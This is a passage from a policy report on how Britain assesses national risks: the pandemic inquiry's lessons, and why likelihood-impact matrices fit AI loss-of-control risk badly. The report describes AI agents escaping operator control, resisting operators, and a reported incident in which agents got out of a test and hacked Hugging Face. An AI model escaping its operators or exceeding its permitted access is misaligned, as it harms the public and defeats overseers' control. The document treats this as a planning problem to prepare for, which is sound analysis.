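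Hallett also found that officials took too little account of vulnerable people and failed to connect the assessment to what the country could do. She suggested that they also work backwards from existing capabilities, because a country that can test and trace on a large scale faces a smaller risk from the same virus.

### What officials said in their defence

Hammond argued that nobody could plan for everything. The system was supposed to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly, and her unit had too few staff to write many pandemic scenarios. Officials described the thinking as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

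This defence has some merit. Experts throughout the Western world considered flu the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. Preparing for one emergency can also help with another. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, said no-deal planning had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19 because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy.

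Several departments and witnesses went further and called Covid-19 a "black swan", a catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This is much less convincing, because the World Health Organization had listed SARS and MERS among the diseases that most urgently needed research in 2017, and in 2018 it added "disease X" to represent an unknown pathogen. British officials could have added one similar scenario to their 2019 assessment without writing the many scenarios that Hammond thought unaffordable.

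Hallett, however, knew which disease had come. If flu had struck in 2020, the choice of scenario would have looked sensible, but the unfinished lessons from Cygnus would have mattered just as much.

### Reforms up to July 2026

Officials replaced the influenza scenario in 2022 with one for pandemics in general, and raised the likelihood of both a pandemic and a smaller outbreak of a new disease, according to an extract the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released from the classified assessment. The Department of Health and Social Care told a parliamentary committee that, in line with the new assessment, it had changed its oversight of pandemic planning to cover all pathogens with pandemic potential. This is a rare documented link between a revised risk entry and a change in a department's planning, though Covid-19 prompted both.

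Replacing the strategy took much longer. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) came out on 25 March 2026, more than 14 years after the document it replaced, and ministers announced £1 billion for health protection alongside it. By 2030 the government wants to have tested response plans for five main routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. Planning by route makes sense because the route determines which measures work, and face masks, for example, do not stop mosquito bites.

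The UK government's 2026 guide to the register rates the impact of a pandemic caused by "disease X" as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25% over five years. The risk has been renamed since the old estimate of 3% a year for flu, but that estimate falls in the same band, and officials still assume that up to half the population could fall ill.

In September 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended assessing several scenarios for each risk, which officials may begin to do in 2027. Health planners already have more scenarios to use, because the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (HSRA) in June 2026. The HSRA supplements the register with more detail on health risks, and its scenarios cover seven themes, including respiratory, bloodborne and insect-borne diseases.

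The government also tested its preparations in Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. It used early findings in the new strategy and planned to publish a full report in winter 2026. Hallett had recommended publishing a report within three months of any exercise and an action plan within six, but the government says a report on a large exercise may take up to 12 months. Even so, publishing it would be more open than the government was about Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court.

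Hallett also wanted an independent body, established by law, to examine preparedness. The UK government refused and proposed panels of experts instead. An outsider will chair each panel, which will read plans, interview officials and recommend improvements. The government has promised to publish the conclusions and its response, except where security prevents this. It expected the panels to start work in April 2026, but in July the Cabinet Office still said the full programme would launch after its pilot.

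The panels could expose another gap like the missing plan for SARS, but their independence is limited because the Cabinet Office decides when to convene them and helps lead the planning they will examine. The government has separately begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot assessment of a wider range of scenarios, covering both their impact and the country's ability to respond. This is close to Hallett's idea of working backwards from capabilities.

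### What carries over to AI

The history of Cygnus suggests that officials could give AI an acute entry, even at the top of the register, and still leave most of the resulting work unfinished. Any public account of the entry would need to list the unfinished tasks and their deadlines.

An AI entry with a single scenario could also repeat the mistake made with SARS. If officials described only a runaway agent that engineers shut down within a day, the impact score would be low just because the engineers had succeeded. A second scenario in which they failed would show planners what the country needed in reserve.

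Officials should also assess the side effects of the response. To contain a dangerous agent, a government might order a company to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks rely on, as suddenly as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026.

The pandemic method carries over less well to AI for estimating likelihood. Officials could derive 3% a year from three pandemics in a century, but so few cases give only a rough estimate, with a standard 95% range of about 0.6% to 9%. Officials have no past disasters to count for a runaway AI agent, and AI changes so quickly that several quiet years would be weak evidence about the next few.

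AI planners also have no established profession like epidemiology to draw on. Infectious disease specialists can recommend testing and isolation for a new virus because they understand how diseases spread. There is much less agreement about how to contain a runaway AI agent.

Professional advisers can still miss things. A member of the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses told the inquiry that tasks from ministers and officials had left the group no time to consider the unexpected. Whitty suggested that such groups should spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on their own. The same split would suit advisers on AI, since ministers may not know which questions to ask.

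Governments can also draw the wrong lesson from early incidents. Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS, and swine flu was mild for most people. Hallett thinks this gave British governments a false sense of security. South Korea had a serious MERS outbreak in 2015 and afterwards built up its laboratories and isolation beds. This helped it find and isolate Covid-19 cases quickly in early 2020. The incidents with AI agents in summer 2026 were far from national disasters, so British officials could take them either as a warning or as reassurance.

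## Why likelihood-impact scores fit unprecedented AI risks badly

Officials have no past disasters from which to estimate the chance of losing control of AI. Even if they knew the probabilities exactly, a likelihood-impact matrix could still rank a small risk above a much larger one.

### Two risks on the British scales

On the National Risk Register's scale for deaths, a scenario that would kill more than 1,000 people gets a 5, the highest impact score. If officials compared two such accidents over the register's five-year window, both would get a 5 for deaths, even if one would kill far more people than the other.

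| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within five years | 10% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,500 | 10 million |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Impact score | 5 | 5 |
| Expected deaths | 150 | 10,000 |

Expected deaths are the chance of an event multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause, or the average toll if the same five years could be repeated many times. By this measure, risk B is about 67 times as serious as risk A, but on the matrix both are in the catastrophic column and risk A is three rows higher.

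Risk A would share its cell with the "disease X" pandemic, which the UK government also scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The 2019 flu scenario assumed 820,000 deaths, so two entries in the same cell could differ more than 500-fold in deaths.

A planner could fairly object that the 0.1% is a guess and shouldn't outweigh a well-supported estimate for a smaller disaster. If the true chance of risk B were 0.001%, its expected deaths would fall to 100 and risk A would deserve its higher place. But the bottom band covers every chance under 0.2%, so risk B scores 1 either way, and the matrix doesn't help planners decide which chance is right.

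Expert disagreement about likelihood is another problem. If three experts put an AI event's likelihood at 0.1%, 3% and 10%, their estimates score 1, 3 and 4. Officials could publish the middle score with a line showing the range, but the line would cover four of the five likelihood rows.

The score would also depend on how officials classify the event. They assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, and an agent that escapes its operators is not quite an attack or an ordinary accident. If the yearly chance stays the same, 10% over five years is about 4% over two, so classifying the event as malicious would lower its score from 4 to 3.

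### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics behind such reversals. He treated the true size of a risk as its probability multiplied by its impact, and asked how well the colours on a matrix, from green for low priority to red for high, could match it. A management blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), explains the three conditions he set:

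- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a risk whose probability and impact both rise gradually must pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox required it only for the red and green cells.

These conditions are hard to meet. A line joining equally large risks on the grid slopes downwards, because if two risks have the same product of likelihood and impact, the one with the bigger impact must be less likely. Cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so the line cuts across cells. If a red cell shared a border with a green one, a line of equal risk crossing the middle of that border would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks would be larger than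 some red ones. Red and green cells therefore can't share a border, and a consistent matrix needs at least three colours.

Cox then proved that the entire bottom row and left column must be green, and that the row and column next to them can't contain any red. So on a three-by-three grid, only the top right cell can be red. Britain's logarithmic scales straighten the curved lines of equal risk, but the lines still slope downwards and cut across the cells, so the problem remains.

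The rule about the bottom row is awkward for AI because risk B is in that row and would have to be green. Cox's proof also assumes that impact has a maximum, but the top British band has no stated limit. The cell for catastrophic risks with a likelihood under 0.2% includes both risks with almost no expected deaths and a disaster that would kill all 69 million people in the country, with up to about 138,000 expected deaths.

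If officials coloured this cell green, some green risks would be far larger than risk A, which would presumably be in a red cell. If they coloured it red, some red risks would be smaller than some green ones. Yellow is the only consistent choice, but a planner would learn almost nothing from it. The same difficulty arises on a grid without colours if readers assume that entries nearer the top right are more urgent.

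Cox also found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

### When a matrix does worse than chance

One of Cox's results concerns hazards that become rarer as they become more severe. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A simple matrix divides both scales at 0.5 and rates a hazard "low" if both values are below 0.5, and "medium" if only one is.

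A hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.375 gets a "low" rating, and its true size, frequency times severity, is about 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 gets a "medium" rating, but its true size is only 0.065. The matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, because all the low-rated hazards have a true size of at least 0.125 and all the medium-rated ones are smaller than that. A manager who used the matrix to decide whether a low-rated or a medium-rated hazard was larger would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

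Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this effect in real data on 12 infections that can contaminate donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer (correlation −0.81), so the conditions for Cox's result were present. Yet the matrix ranked the real infections in broadly the right order. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added four invented hazards that followed the trend in the data. Two of these were rated "medium" although they posed a smaller risk than a real virus rated "low".

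Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that managers should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. That is sensible advice for blood banks. But they also found that the largest risk in the "low" category was 1,000 times the smallest, and they could detect the errors only because they had frequencies to calculate the true sizes. Nobody can check a score for loss of control this way. A national register probably also has the pattern Cox warned about, since severe disasters tend to be rarer than mild ones.

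Readers can misunderstand even a well-built matrix. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments in which 2,699 people judged hypothetical floods using the British register's likelihood bands. Participants found it easier to compare risks when the bands were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, to reflect the fivefold steps, than when they were labelled 1 to 5. They were members of the public, so professional planners may do better. The government still numbers the bands 1 to 5 in the 2026 guide, with the percentages alongside, and a reader could easily see risks A and B as three steps apart when one is 100 times as likely as the other.

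### The top band and the excluded extremes

Officials could easily fix part of the problem with risk B by extending the impact scale beyond 5. The thresholds for deaths rise about fivefold with each impact score, and if that pattern continued, a disaster that killed 10 million people would score 10. Each likelihood band is also about five times the one below, so adding the two scores would give a rough measure of expected deaths. Risk A would total 9 and risk B would total 11, correctly ranking B above A.

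A longer scale would help little if officials left the worst outcomes out of the scenario. They plan for a reasonable worst case, which excludes "highly unlikely extremes". The 2026 guide gives no percentage for this phrase. It also describes a total failure of the electricity network as "highly unlikely", yet the register includes such a failure.

Leaving out the extremes usually does little harm for floods, because engineers have long records and a fairly good idea of how much worse a flood could get. But the extremes could account for most of the danger from AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a runaway agent could lead to three outcomes within five years.

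| Outcome | Chance | Deaths | Likelihood and impact scores | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers stop it within a day | 9% | 10 | 4 and 2 | 0.9 |
| It disrupts hospitals and water for weeks | 0.9% | 2,000 | 2 and 5 | 18 |
| Nobody regains control | 0.1% | 10 million | 1 and 5 | 10,000 |

More than 99% of the expected deaths come from the last outcome, which officials would be most likely to exclude. The entry's position would also depend heavily on which outcome they chose as their single scenario. The SARS-like scenario that officials used before Covid-19 had the same weakness.

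### Short windows and shared causes

A five-year window suits hazards whose yearly chance is fairly steady, because officials can reassess them at the next edition. But the chance of an AI disaster may rise as the technology improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert forecast, assuming rapid AI progress, put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. On those figures, an assessment that stopped at 2030 would cover a tenth of the risk through 2100.

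The percentages become less reliable further ahead, so a short window has some advantages. But some preparations take longer than five years. A government that started training specialists or replacing old hospital systems only once the danger fell within the window could easily finish too late.

The matrix also cannot show that several risks share a cause. The register's three new cyber attacks, on water companies, data infrastructure and police systems, each have a likelihood of 5 to 25% within two years. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three happening in the same two years would be 0.1%. If one advance in AI made all three possible at once, the chance could be as high as 10%. The combined emergency would score anywhere from 1 to 4 for likelihood, while the three separate scores stayed the same.

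This matters because the three emergencies would compete for the same specialists. In the 2026 guide, officials ask organisations to consider several emergencies at once, such as a loss of power and water, but readers can't work out the chance of such a combination from the dots on the grid. Vatanpour and colleagues note that users also can't add several low risks together to make a medium one, a related limitation listed in the international standard on risk assessment.

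### Estimating from a few quiet years

Even if a disaster has never happened, a long period without one is useful evidence of how likely it is. If a country has gone 60 years without a particular disaster and conditions have not changed, the upper 95% confidence limit on its yearly chance is about 5%. After only two years, the limit is 78%.

Companies have been selling AI agents widely for only about two years, and the agents of December 2026 can do far more than those of 2024, so the absence of a national disaster so far is consistent with almost any score. There are reliable models of how electricity grids fail, but not of how an AI system would come to resist its operators. Officials who wanted a number would therefore have to ask experts.

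### How far experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested whether argument would bring experts closer together. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 169 people took part, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

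The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing one by 2030 at 0.01%, and the median AI expert put it at 0.35%. For 2100, the figures were about 2% and 12%. The experts may have been unusually worried, since people who volunteer to discuss human extinction for months probably take it seriously, and about half of them dropped out. But the superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI has progressed since then.

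The Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for the causes of their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The project would probably have cleared up a misunderstanding, so the disagreement seems to come from different views of how the world works.

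Estimates made in 2026 depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in May and June, gave a median chance of a catastrophe by 2030 of 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

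The estimates are much higher when catastrophe is defined more broadly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five remained above 10% and all 24 were at least 5%.

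Here a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. A financial crash with no deaths could qualify, which helps explain why the numbers are much higher than the tournament's.

| Group | Event by 2030 | Average or median chance | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.01% | 1 |
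| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 0.35% | 2 |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | The same | 0.08% | 1 |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 1% | On the border of 2 and 3 |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe, broadly defined | 21.5% | 4 |

The tournament forecasts cover about eight years and the others about five, so the scores are approximate. All of these events would get a 5 for impact, and British officials could justify any likelihood score from 1 to 4 by choosing different experts or a different definition.

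The Delphi results also illustrate the problem of shared causes. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if a shared cause made the catastrophes happen together or not at all. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined chance, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

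Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its 2026 panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. Both groups thought that if it happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly 16%, or a likelihood score of 4. British officials could therefore score a moderate AI disaster today without settling the argument about extinction. They would still need to choose a scenario, because 50 deaths would score 3 for impact and $100 billion in damage would score 5.

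### What American officials expect

People who work in national security are just as divided. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% were current or former members of the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

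The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and the answers clustered towards the two ends. A planner who used the median would rely on a figure that relatively few respondents gave.

The question was also vague, so one respondent might have imagined a permanent loss of power over machines while another imagined an agent that briefly disobeyed instructions. On 21 July, six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. On a loose reading of the question, the event respondents were trying to predict had already happened.

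They gave lower probabilities for mass deaths. About 26% saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, while most gave a smaller figure, commonly between 1% and 5%. They also disagreed about how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35% set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. These officials therefore could not have decided what to do from an agreed probability alone. Of the 56 who gave both an estimate and a limit, 61% put the risk at or above their limit.

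The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks and recommendations, so the survey is not a representative sample of American officials. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, which could have raised the median but would not explain why respondents differed so much from one another.

### The defence from common consequences

Emergency planners can reply that they use the register to decide what the country must be able to do, not to add up expected deaths, and that many emergencies require the same capabilities. In its 2026 guide, the UK government says it keeps stockpiles and expert teams that can help in any emergency. On this view, it matters that a risk is on the register, but not where it ranks.

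British practice supports this defence to some extent. The Cabinet Office writes an operational plan for each catastrophic risk, whatever its likelihood, so risk B would get a plan on its impact score alone. A single grid also lets a minister see 95 risks on one page, which a collection of expert essays could not do.

But the government claims more for its method than this, saying in the same guide that consistent scales let planners and businesses "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". It also bases its list of the country's most significant risks on likelihood and impact. A local council with enough money for one exercise a year could reasonably take this as advice to practise for risk A.

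Common consequences also differ in scale. Water tankers that can supply one city for a week would not help much if every city needed them for a year. After losing control of an AI system, officials would also need some things that other emergencies do not require, such as a legal power to disconnect a data centre and staff who can tell whether copies of the system remain elsewhere.

The defence is weakest for prevention. A hospital needs the same backup generator whether a storm or an AI agent cuts off its power, but the generator doesn't make the agent safer. To decide how much to spend on prevention, ministers need some idea of how much harm it would avoid, and they can't get that from a score that is the same for 1,500 deaths as for 10 million.

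### Replacing the scores with probabilities

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 faults in how people build and use risk matrices and recommends replacing the matrices with fully quantitative methods. For a flood, that could mean a curve showing the chance of each level of damage, which would remove the arbitrary borders between bands.

For loss of control, the curve would depend mostly on how officials combined opinions. The two groups of forecasters gave estimates of 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, which would fall in likelihood band 4. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high estimates, is about 1.5% and would fall in band 3. Showing ministers the full set of estimates would still be more honest than giving them either average, because they could see the disagreement and ask about the reasons.

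A less drastic proposal keeps the matrix but changes its inputs. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a way to produce warnings from probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity and a method for checking the warnings afterwards. This would suit storms, because forecasters can compare many warnings with what happened. It could eventually suit minor incidents with AI agents, if companies had to report them. It could not show whether a forecast of a permanent loss of control was any good, because such an event could happen only once.

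### Several scenarios for each risk

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee was concerned that the British government neglected unlikely but severe events and the ways risks combine, and it proposed a government chief risk officer. Even without being able to calculate the chance of losing control of AI, such an officer could have insisted on a named owner and a published scenario for the risk during the years when ministers described it only as an entry in an unpublished register.

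The same year, the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended assessing several scenarios for each risk. Dutch analysts already do this in their national risk assessment, scoring scenarios within one broad theme and plotting them separately. For loss of control, British officials could use something like the three outcomes in the table of invented figures above. They could estimate the chance of the mildest outcome from incident reports, and use the middle one to decide how long hospitals should be able to work without their networks.

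The worst outcome would still be hard to score, because officials would need a likelihood to plot it and the top impact band would hide its size. They could leave it off the grid and publish the range of expert estimates instead. A few scenarios also can't cover every path to disaster, and planners may forget any that are left out. Still, using several scenarios would be safer than relying on one in which the engineers succeed.

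### Starting from vulnerability

Officials could also start with what might break. They would ask how many hospitals depend on the same AI system, how quickly staff could switch it off, and how long they could manage without it, rather than how likely the system is to escape control. Officials can answer these questions without a forecast, and an engineer can test the answers.

Experts may also find it easier to agree about vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how vulnerable different groups were to each AI risk. The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this agreement comes from the scale, since nobody could answer higher than "extremely". The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, which would give officials a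 place to start.

Respondents to the American survey disagreed widely about the odds of losing control, but 59% named the speed of response among the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks. A government could work on both gaps without agreeing on those odds.

Britain is already building tools of this kind, though not for AI. The Cabinet Office is working on an index of how well critical infrastructure could withstand cyber attacks, and planned to test options in 2026. It has also developed a Risk Vulnerability Tool, which estimates how many people certain risks would affect disproportionately. The index is more useful for loss of control, because officials could extend it to measure how much each sector depends on AI agents and whether the sector can work without them.

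A vulnerability assessment would produce a list of repairs, many of them worth making even if no one ever lost control of an AI system. It could miss dangers involving weaknesses nobody has thought of. Ministers also could not use it alone to decide how much to spend on AI compared with floods, because that depends partly on how likely each is.

### The review due to take effect in 2027

The Cabinet Office's current review of the National Security Risk Assessment takes up some of these ideas. Its stated aims are to build in guidance on vulnerable people, make sure the analysis is robust, and consider several scenarios for each risk. Officials plan to start applying its lessons in 2027. They have not said publicly whether they will lengthen the time windows, add impact scores above 5, or estimate the chance of several emergencies happening together.

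Considering several scenarios would help most with loss of control, for the reasons that apply to the Royal Academy of Engineering's proposal. The guidance on vulnerable people would help officials identify those, such as patients who rely on equipment at home, who would suffer first if a hospital or benefits system failed. "Analytical robustness" could mean anything from checking spreadsheets to publishing the full range of expert opinion.

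But the NSRA covers only acute risks. Unless officials also add an acute entry for an AI system that escapes control, they will have no loss-of-control scenario to assess with the improved method.
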